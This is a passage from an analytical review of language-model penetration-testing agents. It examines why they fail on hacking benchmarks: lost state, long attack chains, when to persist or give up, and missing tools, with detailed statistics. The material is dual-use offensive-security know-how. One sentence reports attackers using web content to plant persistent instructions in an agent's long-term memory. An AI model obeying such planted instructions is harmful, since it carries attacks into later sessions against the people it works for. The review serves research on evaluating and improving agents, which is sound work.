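Dividing the work among several short-lived agents keeps each context small but creates another way to lose state. Noumi and colleagues observed agents that finished without writing the requested results file. Unless other software checks for the file, the next stage skips a whole vulnerability class, and the outcome looks the same as if the agent had found no vulnerabilities of that class.

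### Information that the model has but doesn't use

An agent can fail to use information long before that information leaves its context window. Deng and colleagues tested this with 50 tasks, each with one correct response. A typical task was to find a password in earlier tool output and try to log in with it. They added realistic output from other sessions until the text filled between 10% and 90% of the window, and ran every version three times on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

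Accuracy stayed above 90% until the context window was 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80% full. Beyond 40%, the models ignored relevant earlier information in 42% of the failures, invented tool output in 31%, and ran a plausible but wrong command in 27%.

In the 200,000-fragment example, an agent would reach the 40% mark after two or three phases, but nothing would drop out of its window until the seventh. On these figures, the agent would start failing to use information in its window before it lost any. However, the three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long texts better. The largest window of the three was also about eight times the size of the smallest, so 40% was roughly 51,000 fragments for GPT-4o and 400,000 for Gemini. With only one set of percentages for all three models, we can't tell whether the decline depends on the share of the window in use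 or on the amount of text.

An agent can also lose information it overlooks when it summarizes an output. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines failure logs from VulnBot, a system in which several agents share notes in plain text. In one pattern, the flag appeared in the middle of a long output, and the model's summary mentioned the output but not the flag. If later steps see only the summary, the agent can no longer find the flag by rereading more carefully.

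### Outdated and misattributed information

On long tasks, VulnBot also confused the machine it was working from with the machine it was testing, and searched for the flag on the wrong one. It repeated stages it had already completed and began to doubt flags it had already found. Wang and colleagues don't count these cases, so their paper shows that such errors occur but not how often.

According to Help Net Security, the review of 111 studies found that agents in many systems recorded information under the wrong machine, identity, credential, route or session. The reviewers attribute most failed attempts to move between machines to an outdated picture of the network, in which credentials or routes no longer matched. That finding concerns networks, but a similar problem occurs in web applications when a session expires while the agent is still using it.

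A lapsed session can be hard to detect. Noumi and colleagues explain that developers of the common scanning programs expected a person to log in once and then hand the session to the program. If one of several login settings is wrong, the scanner continues as a signed-out visitor. Its traffic looks normal, but its map of the site is missing every page behind the login. An agent that relies on this map will treat the application as much smaller than it is.

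The reviewers recommend that an agent record a credential's source, owner, permitted target, expiry and authorised test method before trying it. They also cite Incalmo, a research system that reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, compared with three for the strongest competing system. This suggests that language models can, in principle, complete long chains of steps. But Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance on the live university network in the study by Lin and colleagues, and Help Net Security doesn't report how much of Incalmo's success in simulation came from keeping better track of state.

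An agent that keeps more information for longer also keeps bad information. In one study from the review, attackers used web content to plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The instructions persisted into later sessions and affected the agent's work on other sites.

### How the failures change with depth

If agents often fail because they lose track of state, such failures should become more common as chains get longer. The counts by Deng and colleagues fit this pattern. On XBOW, where chains have one to three steps, better tools would fix 68% of failures. On GOAD, where chains have five to ten steps, 79% of failures would remain even with better tools.

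These two benchmarks differ in content as well as depth. XBOW consists of web applications, while GOAD is a network of Windows machines. Specialised knowledge still made some difference on GOAD. With GPT-5, a system designed for such networks took over two of the five machines, while the other four systems took over one each.

A better test is to add components to one system and see where each helps. Deng and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2, starting from an agent with ordinary command-line access.

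| Components | XBOW challenges solved | Practice machines, of 13 | GOAD machines, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty estimates and search as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With the memory store as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer brought the largest gain on XBOW and none on GOAD, which fits the idea that tools matter most on short tasks. The memory store keeps records of machines, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities outside the conversation, and gives the model only those relevant to its current step. With the store, the agent took over a fourth machine on GOAD. The researchers credit the store with preserving the credentials needed for that takeover, though a difference of one machine is a coarse measure of its effect.

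The store's gain of eight percentage points on XBOW is harder to explain by saying that it keeps the model from losing track of earlier steps, because the full system makes a median of only 12 model calls per challenge. The harder challenges may take many more calls, or the store may help by giving the model a shorter and more relevant text. The researchers also added the store last, so its contribution might have been different if they had added it before the search procedure.

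### The arithmetic of chained steps

There is also a purely mathematical reason for long chains to fail more often. As in the booking-site example, an agent that gets each of n independent steps right with probability p completes them all with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, the results are:

| Steps | Probability of completing all of them |
|---|---|
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% |

To have a 90% chance of completing 30 steps, an agent would need to get each one right about 99.65% of the time. A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how far the agent got. In *AutoPenBench* (2024), an agent using GPT-4o solved 29% of seven web tasks on its own, and it completed an average of 40% of the required steps in the tasks it failed.

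The formula assumes that one mistake ends the attempt, which is wrong if every model call counts as a step. PentestGPT v2 made a median of 234 calls on GOAD. If each call had a 99% chance of being right and one wrong call ended the attempt, the system would succeed in about one run in ten. But with its stronger models, it took over the same four machines in all three trials. Most wrong calls must have wasted time without ending the attempt.

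Recovery can be included in the formula. Let r be the probability that the agent notices a failed step, and q the probability that a second try succeeds. With one retry allowed, the chance of getting past a step becomes

s = p + (1 − p) × r × q

and the chance of completing the chain is sⁿ. Take p as 95% and n as 30. If the agent notices 80% of its errors, and a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, it completes the chain 70% of the time, compared with 21% without retries. If it notices only 40% of its errors, the figure falls to 39%. The ability to judge whether a step worked thus has a large effect on how long a chain the agent can manage.

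This calculation still assumes that the second try is independent of the first, but an agent that has attached a password to the wrong account will probably make the same mistake again. If the second try succeeds only 30% of the time, an agent that notices 80% of its errors completes 31% of the 30-step chains, only ten percentage points more than it would without retrying.

Errors can also cluster by challenge, which makes single attempts succeed more often than the simple formula predicts but makes repeated attempts less useful. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of the challenges and 90% of steps right on the rest, for the same 95% average. It then completes 52% of 30-step chains in one attempt, compared with the 21% the formula gives. Three attempts raise this only to 56%, whereas an agent with evenly spread errors would rise from 21% to 52%.

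The repeated runs by Bouchari and colleagues showed this kind of clustering between whole attempts. Their plain agent solved 12 of the 30 challenges every time and never solved 11 others.

Scores for separate stages also don't reliably predict how often a whole attack succeeds. *PentestEval* has 12 web scenarios, each requiring a chain of dependent steps. Its models averaged about 0.25 for choosing an attack and about 0.25 for writing the exploit. Multiplying those scores suggests a 6% success rate, but PentestGPT completed 31% of its automated runs from start to finish. The stage scores are averages across nine models and compare separate answers with an expert's, while an agent carrying out a complete run can revise a failed exploit or choose another route.

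Two other systems, PentestAgent and VulnBot, completed 3% and 6%. When a person carried out PentestGPT's instructions, its success rate rose from 31% to 39%. These percentages are consistent with 36 runs per system. If so, the improvement was three runs, which is too few to show that poor execution limited the automated version. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 31% is better evidence of how stages combine than of what current agents can do.

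### Why blind injection is a hard case

In blind injection, an agent must infer hidden data from many small clues. Suppose each response reveals only a yes or a no, and the secret has 32 characters, each with 64 possible values. The secret contains 32 × 6 = 192 bits of information, so the agent needs at least 192 answers. If it interprets and records each answer correctly 99% of the time and never goes back to correct an error, it has only a 15% chance of getting the whole secret right, compared with 82% if its accuracy is 99.9%.

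Each observation is simple to interpret but means little without the ones before it. Bouchari and colleagues write that as observations accumulate, the agent's partial result and the record of how it got there take up more of the context window, its reasoning deteriorates, and its steps become inconsistent. Their agents failed the one blind database injection challenge in their sample, even though its benchmark rating is "easy".

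These agents could run Python programs, which can keep an exact count without using the model's context. The agents may therefore have failed partly because they didn't use a program for the repetitive work, or because the program they wrote had an error. The XBOW results for this class hint at the same explanation, since Jaswal and Baghel's system, which has fixed procedures, did better than David and Gervais's system, which used a stronger model. That comparison covers only three challenges.

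A general memory store doesn't remove the difficulty of keeping track of state. PentestGPT v2 had one and still left nine XBOW challenges unsolved. Four were blind injections that required the agent to infer data from the timing of many responses, and each observation was less reliable because response times also vary for unrelated reasons. The other five combined several attack stages in unfamiliar ways.

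### Keeping the state outside the model

Wang and colleagues reported the largest improvement from changing how an agent keeps track of state. Their system, Intentest, stores what the agent knows in a graph with two kinds of node. *Facts* are findings that the agent has verified and the system never changes. *Intents* are planned lines of investigation. Arrows lead from facts to the intents they justify, and from a completed intent to the new facts it produced. Because the arrows never form a loop, the system can trace each fact back to the findings behind it.

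An agent may start an intent only if verified facts support it. For each intent, the scheduler gives the model the relevant part of the graph, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the situation from a long history. If the work exceeds its three-minute limit, the model has another 90 seconds to save any partial findings. A separate module compares the current situation with reports of past attacks and suggests what to try next.

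Wang and colleagues tested Intentest and five other systems on web challenges from past competitions. All six used DeepSeek V4 Pro and had a limit of 40 rounds per challenge. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages, which are consistent with a set of 34 challenges.

| System | Easy, of 11 | Medium, of 11 | Hard, of 12 | All, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 11 | 10 | 9 | 30 (88%) |
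| VulnBot | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 (44%) |
| Claude Code | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 (41%) |
| Pentest-R1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 (35%) |
| PentestGPT, with a person entering its commands | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 (29%) |
| PentestAgent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 (9%) |

The difference between Intentest and each of the others is too large to be chance (p < 0.001 overall), and the model can't explain it because all the systems use the same one. The difference also widens on harder challenges, as one would expect if the other systems were losing track of state. But harder challenges also demand more knowledge and persistence, which could also explain the pattern.

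Intentest's library of past attacks can't account for its higher success rate, because the system solved exactly the same challenges when the researchers switched off the module that uses the library. The module did shorten successful attempts, from an average of 11 rounds to seven overall and from 18.3 to 9.4 on hard challenges.

The researchers conclude that the graph determines which challenges Intentest can solve. But they did not test Intentest without the graph, because the whole system depends on it, and VulnBot differs from Intentest in its tools and organisation as well as its memory. They therefore call their evidence "corroborating rather than conclusive".

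Claude Code solved no hard challenges, which Wang and colleagues attribute to truncated context and drift away from the goal. But its failed attempts at them ended after 20.5 rounds on average, about half the limit. Its instructions allowed it to give up and stated that some challenges have no answer, so it may have failed because it stopped early, without having forgotten anything.

One hard challenge also suggests that storing a fact in the graph isn't enough if the agent doesn't use it. The agent discovered early that the application's source code was exposed. With the suggestion module off, it didn't connect this discovery to its later steps and spent many rounds on pages without the flaw. With the module on, it made the connection and went to the relevant code. The graph was active in both versions.

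Storing a login as a permanent fact is also awkward, because the login can expire ten minutes after the agent verifies it. The experiment doesn't measure errors from outdated information separately, so its results are mainly about forgetting.

A more decisive test would replace the graph with a plain list of the same facts and leave the scheduler and tools unchanged. If the agent solved as many challenges with the list, the benefit would come from keeping facts outside the context, whatever their form. Until someone runs that test, the memory store in PentestGPT v2 provides the better-controlled estimate, because adding it was the only change to the system. It raised the XBOW score by eight percentage points, compared with the 44 points that separate Intentest from VulnBot. The two experiments used different models and challenges, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the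 larger gap may have causes other than memory.

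## Persisting, switching and giving up

Even with a perfect record of its findings and failed attempts, an agent has to decide how long to pursue a line of attack, when to try another and when to stop. Its step budget is limited, so each step it takes on one path leaves fewer for the others.

### Four errors and their signs

| Error | What the trace shows | When the same behaviour is reasonable |
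|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early | The agent quits with steps left and good leads untried | The remaining leads cost more than they are likely to return |
| Repeating a failed approach | The agent sends nearly the same request again although nothing has changed | It has a new login or token, or the result depends on timing |
| Committing to one path too soon | The agent works at length on its first idea before looking at the rest of the application | The early evidence for that idea is very strong |
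| Exploring without acting on a finding | The agent confirms something useful, then continues to gather information | It needs one more fact before it can use the finding |

To tell which column an action belongs in, a reader of the trace usually has to know what information the agent had at that moment. On the invented booking site, the agent was right to request the report page a second time because it had gained a token since the first request.

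Deng and colleagues attributed 16% of their 200 failed traces (32) to premature commitment and 12% (24) to exploring without exploiting. The margin of error on each figure is about five percentage points, so the sample doesn't show which error is more common. Their scheme has no category for early stopping or loops, so any trace that ended either way has a different label.

Staying on a bad path and abandoning a good one are errors that call for opposite corrections. An agent that switches more readily will waste less time on bad paths but abandon more good ones, so a general instruction to persist, or to move on, can reduce one error while increasing the other.

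### Two agents that wandered off

Bouchari and colleagues published excerpts from two traces to illustrate what they call scholar-like enumeration, in which an agent works through plausible but irrelevant possibilities.

In the first, an online shop let a customer open other people's receipts, a case of broken access control. The agent confirmed the flaw at step 9. It then spent six steps, 12% of its 50-step budget, guessing the addresses of pages that might contain a flag, and found nothing. It eventually went back to the receipts and still found the flag by step 22.

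The second agent faced a filter that blocked certain inputs. It tested the filter methodically and had confirmed a way past it by step 31, but never used that method. It spent much of its remaining budget searching the site's image files for hidden text, and at one point pursued a few letters that happened to resemble part of a flag. The run ended at step 50 without success.

The second agent would probably not have found the flag even if it had used its discovery, because this was a cross-site scripting challenge and the agents in this experiment had no browser to complete such an attack with. The trace is good evidence that an agent can drop its best lead, but it is of little use for estimating how much this lowers the chance of success.

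Both detours look like items from a checklist. Designers of security competitions sometimes hide flags in image files or on pages with obvious names, and a model trained on many published solutions may fall back on checking these places when it has no clear next step. The traces are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

### Loops

An agent in a loop keeps acting without learning anything new. Ren and colleagues describe agents that ran one scanning program after another with almost the same settings, and agents that changed tools after a minor error without finding out what had gone wrong. An agent that changes tools this way may still be testing the same thing.

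Their notes on individual HackWorld challenges allow a count of the failures that they attributed to a "meaningless loop".

| Model and format | Annotated failures | Attributed to a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshot | 33 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 30 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, screenshot | 34 | 32 |
| Claude 4 Opus, screenshot | 32 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshot and text outline | 32 | 31 |

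The loop counts can't show how often agents loop, because whoever wrote the notes probably applied the label differently from one batch to the next. In the last row, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2 loops to 31 when it received a text outline of the page along with the screenshot, yet it solved one more challenge than before. A real change in behaviour could also explain this jump, but that seems less likely. Inconsistent labelling could also account for the first four rows, where the Claude 4 models have far more loops than their predecessors, so looping may not help to explain their poor results.

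Repetition can also be a symptom of another problem. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) tested two kinds of language-model agent on simulated network attacks, and both repeated actions more often in the episodes they lost. One agent lost 13 episodes, and in 12 of them it used up its allowed actions after getting stuck on invalidly formatted commands. A scaffold that corrected the format might have ended the loop without improving the agent's judgement. The other agent repeated actions more often in longer episodes. Failed episodes can be long, so their length may explain some of the link between repetition and failure.

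Newer agents seem to repeat themselves less. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 40 web challenges at once and measured the share of observations that repeated an earlier one. That share was under 5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and under 1% for GPT-5.2. This agrees with the runs in which Lovelace and colleagues found no repeated discovery tasks. Neither measure would detect an agent that keeps trying new variations of a bad idea.

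### What a planner and an evaluator changed

The three scaffolds that Bouchari and colleagues compared each solved 19 challenges, but their failed runs ended differently. The plain agent often ran to the 50-step limit, while the agent with a planner usually stopped at about 40 steps.

Stopping at step 40 left the planned agent more steps than it usually needed to succeed. Its successful runs averaged 10 steps on easy challenges, 17 on medium ones and 22 on hard ones, so an agent still working at step 40 had already taken nearly twice as many steps as a typical success on a hard challenge. Although it stopped earlier, the planned agent succeeded in 53 of 90 runs, compared with 45 for the plain agent. It also cost less, averaging $0.59 per run against the plain agent's $0.90, or $1.00 per successful run against $1.80. However, it took almost three times as long per run.

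Bouchari and colleagues say the planned agent quits once it determines that its plan is wrong. It may be right about the plan, but the challenge could still be solvable, and a human tester who reached the same conclusion would look for another plan. The planner had missed the flaw in seven challenges, and an agent that quits in such a case saves about ten steps but gets no closer to finding the flaw.

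The evaluator had a less obvious effect on persistence. When the agent had an evaluator but no planner, failed runs contained more rejections than successful ones: three versus one on easy challenges, seven versus three on medium ones, and seven versus four on hard ones. Bouchari and colleagues infer that failing agents get into a loop with the evaluator as they try to correct their course. But the failed runs were also much longer, which explains most of the extra rejections. The evaluator rejected 6% of steps in failed runs and 11% in successful ones on easy challenges, 16% and 14% on medium ones, and 19% and 16% on hard ones.

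This kind of evaluator isn't well suited to stopping loops anyway. It judged each action without seeing the full record of the run, so it could approve the tenth variation of a failed idea as readily as the first.

### When stopping is a sound judgement

Whether an agent should stop depends on its chance of success if it continues, the cost of further steps and what else it could do with them. Suppose a flag is worth $10 and each step costs five cents. Ten more steps cost 50 cents, so they are worth taking if they have more than a 5% chance of producing the flag and the agent has no better use for the money.

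Most benchmarks leave out the last two considerations. These benchmarks give no credit for unused steps or for giving up, so an agent can only gain by continuing. It should therefore run to the step limit, provided it uses its steps on the best remaining leads. The agent that searched the image files was right to keep going, but it should have pursued a better lead.

Bouchari and colleagues told their agents to give up if they believed that a challenge was unsolvable. A person had solved all 30 challenges, so an agent that gave up was always wrong to believe this. But it could still be right that it couldn't solve the challenge itself, because some challenges were beyond an agent without a browser. On a real system, a client would want to know whether the agent stopped because it found no flaw, ran out of ideas or lacked a tool, and the decision to give up doesn't alone show which.

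The clearest suggestion that an agent stopped too early comes from the comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which Claude Code quit hard challenges about halfway through its allowance of rounds. Intentest solved most of those challenges with the same model, so productive leads remained. It is less clear whether Claude Code would have found them in its remaining rounds.

An agent that gives up on one attempt can start another. Suppose it has 60 steps, which it can use for one long attempt or three attempts of 20 steps each. Assume, with made-up numbers, that 40% of attempts start on a productive path. Of these, 75% succeed within 20 steps and 95% within 60. Of the others, none succeed within 20 steps and 15% succeed within 60.

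The long attempt has a 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 47% chance of success. Each short attempt has a 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% chance, so at least one of the three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If a flag is worth $10 and all 60 steps are paid for, the expected gain is $1.70 for the long attempt and $3.57 for the three short ones. Starting over is better here because it gives the agent new chances to begin on the right path.

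The advantage depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that the agent starts well 80% of the time on half the challenges and never on the other half, which gives the same average of 40%.

| How good starts are distributed | One attempt of 60 steps | Three attempts of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely on every challenge | 47% | 66% |
| Confined to half of the challenges | 47% | 47% |

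The short attempts now gain nothing, because on half the challenges the agent makes the same bad start three times. The repeated runs by Bouchari and colleagues look more like the second row. Short attempts also rule out any solution that needs more than 20 steps, and the planned agent's successes on hard challenges averaged 22 steps.

When several targets are available, an agent can also give up on one and try another. In the experiment by Rani and colleagues, 40 challenges ran side by side, each with a fixed budget. Gemini 3 Pro worked through all 40 and solved 11. Claude Opus 4.5 worked through 31 and solved seven, and GPT-5.2 also solved seven after working through all 40, so covering more targets evidently doesn't guarantee more flags.

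### Whether more steps help

If agents fail mainly because they run out of steps, a larger budget should help. Ren and colleagues tested two models on HackWorld with three step limits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11.1% of the challenges with a limit of 15 steps, 11.1% with 50 and 16.7% with 100. The open model UI-TARS solved none at any of the three limits.

With 36 challenges, these percentages mean four, four and six successes. Two extra successes are weak evidence for Ren and colleagues' description of the increase as a natural benefit of further exploration. Even if the 100-step runs solved the same four challenges and two more, a standard test for paired results gives a p-value of 0.5, so ordinary variation between runs could easily produce the difference.

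The increase, if real, took many more steps per flag. Raising the limit from 15 to 100 allowed up to 85 more steps on each of the 32 unsolved challenges, or up to 2,720 steps for two more flags. The first four flags took at most 540 steps in total. Using the same number of steps for separate 15-step attempts might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test this.

In harder tests, too, agents mostly fail before reaching the turn limit. *ExploitBench* (2026) tracks agents through successive stages of exploiting a software bug, with up to 300 turns each. Eight of the nine agents typically stalled before completing an exploit, with widely varying amounts of their budget left. The ninth, Claude Mythos Preview, completed full exploits under the same limit. These are not web challenges, but the results suggest that more turns alone would not generally be enough for agents to succeed.

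Extra steps can also bring an agent closer to its goal without getting it there, and only partial credit would show that progress. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore divided ten practice machines into checkpoints, such as recovering a password. In preliminary tests, no agent took complete control of any machine, but the best of ten models averaged 35% on the checkpoint measure. Agents did worst on tasks that required making unusual discoveries or adapting over a long attempt.

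### The difficulty-estimation hypothesis

Deng and colleagues attribute all the complexity barriers, not just poor choices of where to look, to the lack of a running difficulty estimate. An agent that can't tell a three-step path from a thirty-step one has no basis for leaving the longer path, so it commits too soon. An agent that can't judge when it has enough evidence keeps exploring, and one that doesn't track how full its context window is loses earlier findings.

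The argument is persuasive for the first two errors but less so for the third, forgetting, because an agent can know exactly how hard a path is and still forget a password. In Deng and colleagues' own results, the separate memory store raised PentestGPT v2's scores on all three benchmarks even after they had added difficulty estimates. If poor estimates were the only cause of forgetting, the store should have helped less.

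The agents' search behavior fits the hypothesis better. On the 13 practice machines, the original PentestGPT followed a path for an average of 12.4 steps before switching, compared with 5.1 for PentestGPT v2. The newer system also backtracked more often (34% versus 8%).

On one machine, the original system obtained scrambled passwords from a database and tried to recover the originals by guessing. It failed 47 times without looking for another way past the login. PentestGPT v2 also tried guessing, but repeated failure raised its estimate of the difficulty, which prompted it to look for an alternative. It needed its reference documents to find one, and it eventually took over the machine.

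### Whether the test supports it

The main test of the hypothesis is the reported fall in complexity barriers from 58% to 27%, with capability gaps unchanged. Deng and colleagues give this result only in their introduction, without saying which agents and benchmarks they used, how many runs they did, or what total the percentages are based on.

The figures are most consistent if they are shares of the original failures, which would mean that 31 of every 100 disappeared. Alternatively, the number of capability gaps may have stayed the same, with complexity barriers making up 27% of the remaining failures.

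| What the 27% is a share of | Capability gaps left | Complexity barriers left | All failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 100 failures | 42 | 27 | 69 |
| The failures that remained | 42 | about 16 | about 58 |

Complexity barriers fall by 53% on the first reading and 73% on the second, a large improvement either way. The test that added one component at a time gives some support to the first reading. Adding difficulty estimates and the search procedure that uses them reduced unsolved targets across the three benchmarks from about 40 to 28 out of 122, a fall of 31%. The match with the first reading may be a coincidence, since those agents had already received better tools.

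The unchanged rate of capability gaps is surprising. If better choices got 31 agents past their planning errors, one would expect some of them to fail next because of a missing tool or a badly written command. Those failures count as capability gaps, so the rate would rise. Either almost none of the agents had a second problem, or the two rates don't come from a simple before-and-after comparison of the same tasks.

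Better planning, without any estimate of difficulty, could explain part of the improvement. The component test added the difficulty estimates and the search procedure together, so it can't separate their effects. An agent that keeps an organised list of paths and returns to neglected ones may do better even without knowing how hard each path is. The planner in Bouchari and colleagues' study used no difficulty score, yet adding the planner and evaluator together reduced failed runs by 18%, from 45 to 37.

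Deng and colleagues varied the weight given to the difficulty estimates when they tuned their system. At a weight of zero, the agent ignored difficulty when choosing its next path but otherwise searched in the same way.

| Weight given to difficulty | Backtracking rate | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 68.4% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 71.2% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 73.8% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 72.1% |
| 1 | 51% | 69.8% |

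The best weight improved completion by 5.4 percentage points and cut the number of unfinished subtasks by about 17%. This is the most direct evidence that the estimates themselves help, and it suggests a smaller effect than the fall from 58% to 27%. Deng and colleagues chose the best of five settings on the same 30 traces they used for tuning, which exaggerates the gain. But the comparison also misses some of the estimates' effect, because even at a weight of zero they influenced when the agent explored, attacked or abandoned a path.

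The bottom rows also show that more switching isn't always better. At the highest weight, the agent backtracked about half the time but completed little more than it did with no weight.

Deng and colleagues' claim that agents can't estimate difficulty may also be too strong, since the model in their pilot study ranked paths fairly well when asked. An agent can use a correct ranking to choose which path to try next, but it needs more than a ranking to decide when to stop altogether, because even the best remaining path may not be worth pursuing.

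*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) makes a single cause look less likely. It examined attempts to move between machines in a network and found bottlenecks in planning, execution, recovery and the scaffold, depending on the scenario and the scaffold's setup. The study covers only two scenarios, selects high-performing attempts and relies on language models as judges, so it can't show how common each bottleneck is. It recommends checking whether an agent adapts meaningfully when it retries, which a simple count of repeated actions would miss.

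Difficulty estimates can also make an agent stop too early. PentestGPT v2 took over every practice machine except one, which used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the service and tried three times to provoke a useful error. After all three attempts failed, the estimated difficulty rose and the agent abandoned the path. Deng and colleagues say it followed its rules correctly, but the machine was solvable and this was the service it needed to exploit.

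Patience can also waste attempts. In tuning, the least patient setting wrongly abandoned 8.4% of paths and wasted an average of 2.1 attempts on hopeless ones, while the most patient wrongly abandoned 1.2% and wasted 6.9 attempts. Completion varied by less than three percentage points across all the settings, so exactly when the agent gave up mattered little within this range. None of these settings would necessarily have helped with the custom protocol, because a fourth or fifth attempt is useful only if the agent has something new to try.

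## Separating the model's limits from missing tools and scaffolds

The agent that gave up on the custom protocol may have lacked documentation or been unable to work out the protocol by experiment. The benchmark records the same failure either way. The outcome of any run depends on the model, its tools, scaffold and budget, and whether the model refuses the task. Researchers have to change one of these and hold the others fixed to find out which caused a failure, and few experiments do this cleanly.

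### Browsers and simultaneous requests

Bouchari and colleagues attribute some of their agents' failures to missing capabilities that engineers could add, namely a browser for cross-site scripting and concurrent actions for race conditions. They attribute the rest to weaknesses in reasoning. Their sample had three cross-site scripting challenges and one race condition, so missing capabilities explain at most four of the eleven failures, and adding them would have raised the score from 19 to at most 23 of 30.

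Even four may be an overestimate. Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex on all 104 XBOW challenges without adding a browser component. With GPT-5.5, it succeeded in 44 of 46 attempts at the 23 challenges tagged as cross-site scripting. If the three challenges from the smaller sample carry that tag, Codex must have solved at least two of them, because only two attempts failed. Deng and colleagues list 38 tools for PentestGPT v2, none of which is a dedicated browser, and that system left only nine challenges unsolved in total.

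One possible explanation is that the challenges supply the browser. Cross-site scripting acts on another user, so a challenge has to simulate a victim. If it does so with an automated browser, an agent can send its attack there and read the outcome. Codex may also have found a browser on the machine it was using. Having its own browser would still help an agent test its work, and Jaswal and Baghel's system, which has one, did well on this class with an older model. But the lack of a browser tool doesn't seem to have made failure inevitable.

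It is also unclear whether the scaffold prevented agents from exploiting the race condition. Bouchari and colleagues say that their agents couldn't attempt it properly because they take one action at a time, but a single action can run a Python program that sends several requests at once. Claude Code could also have started parallel subagents, but it didn't infer that the challenge called for simultaneous requests.

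The agents may not have realised that timing mattered. Excluding the three cross-site scripting challenges, the agent with a planner failed eight, and the planner had named the right flaw in only one of those eight. It therefore probably missed the race condition, in which case the agent would not have used a better way to run parallel actions. The evidence is thin because there was only one challenge of this kind and one Claude Code run. A researcher could test this explanation by telling the agent that timing matters without giving it any new tools. If it then succeeded, it had failed earlier because it didn't recognise that timing mattered.

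### What tool documentation changed

Deng and colleagues carried out the clearest test of missing knowledge when they supplied the original PentestGPT with documentation for tools it had lacked. They also ran the system with GPT-5, so three of the four cells in this table of XBOW scores are filled.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added documentation | 27% | 42% |
| With the added documentation | 38% | not reported |

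Giving GPT-4o the documentation raised its score by 11 percentage points, and switching to GPT-5 without documentation raised it by 15, to 42%. If the two gains add together, GPT-5 with documentation would score about 53%. If the documentation gives GPT-5 no new information, its score would stay close to 42%. The missing test of GPT-5 with documentation would show whether a lack of documentation is a lasting obstacle or was mainly a problem for GPT-4o.

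Deng and colleagues lean towards the second view, arguing that many features of existing systems, including retrieval of tool documentation, compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Yet in their test of PentestGPT v2, the tool layer raised GPT-5.2's score from 54% to 68%, a larger gain than the documentation had brought with GPT-4o. Besides supplying documentation, the tool layer checks commands before they run, converts their output into a fixed format and tries an alternative when a tool fails. These functions could help a model that doesn't need the documentation but still makes careless mistakes with its tools.

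### A plain coding agent as the baseline

Much of a specialised system's score may come from the model and an ordinary loop of writing code, running it and reading the output, although the system usually gets credit for the whole score. Dhakal and colleagues tested how much a model can do with that loop alone. They ran three general coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, through all 104 challenges twice, using GPT-5 in each agent. Every challenge had a fresh random flag and a spending limit of $0.75. The agents had no specialised security planner, long-term memory store or search procedure.

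They then repeated the test on Codex with two sets of security instructions, one written as a detailed task prompt and the other as a whole-system prompt.

| Agent and instructions | First pass | Second pass | Solved in either | Solved in both | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, default | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| Codex, detailed task prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | 54 | $32.81 |
| Codex, whole-system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | 53 | $32.28 |
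| OpenCode, default | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi, default | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex, a general coding agent with no security additions, solved 67% of the challenges in each of two passes, 78% in at least one and 57% in both. The five specialised systems that Deng and colleagues tested with GPT-5 did much worse, solving 40% to 49%, counting the best of three trials.

Codex solved fewer challenges on average with either security prompt, and both made it more expensive to run. The drop is only weak evidence that such prompts do harm, since two passes with the same whole-system prompt differed by eight challenges. But the lack of improvement counts against the idea that agents fail because they haven't been told how a penetration tester works. A narrower instruction, such as to use a standard word list when searching for folders, could still help with a specific bad habit.

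The three coding agents also performed differently, though none of them is a security system. In the first pass, Codex's lead over each of the others was statistically significant (p = 0.015 and p = 0.023). Codex led partly because it was more persistent, while OpenCode and Pi usually stopped long before reaching the spending limit. A failed Codex run cost $0.51 on average, about two-thirds of the limit, while failed runs by the other two cost about $0.17, less than a quarter of it.

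Dhakal and colleagues conclude that Codex not only spent more than the others but also turned its extra exploration into many more solutions. Their figures support this only modestly. Two OpenCode passes together cost $23.86 and solved 67 challenges, while one Codex pass cost $27.71 and solved 70, so most of the lead disappears at roughly equal cost. Codex is also designed around OpenAI's models, so the ranking might change with a model from another company.

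### How much the specialised systems add

Dhakal and colleagues estimate what a specialised design contributes by subtracting the plain agent's average score from the specialised system's published score with the closest available model. They call the difference the architecture residual.

| Specialised system | Model | Published score | Codex, average pass | Residual | Codex, either pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
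| David and Gervais | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |

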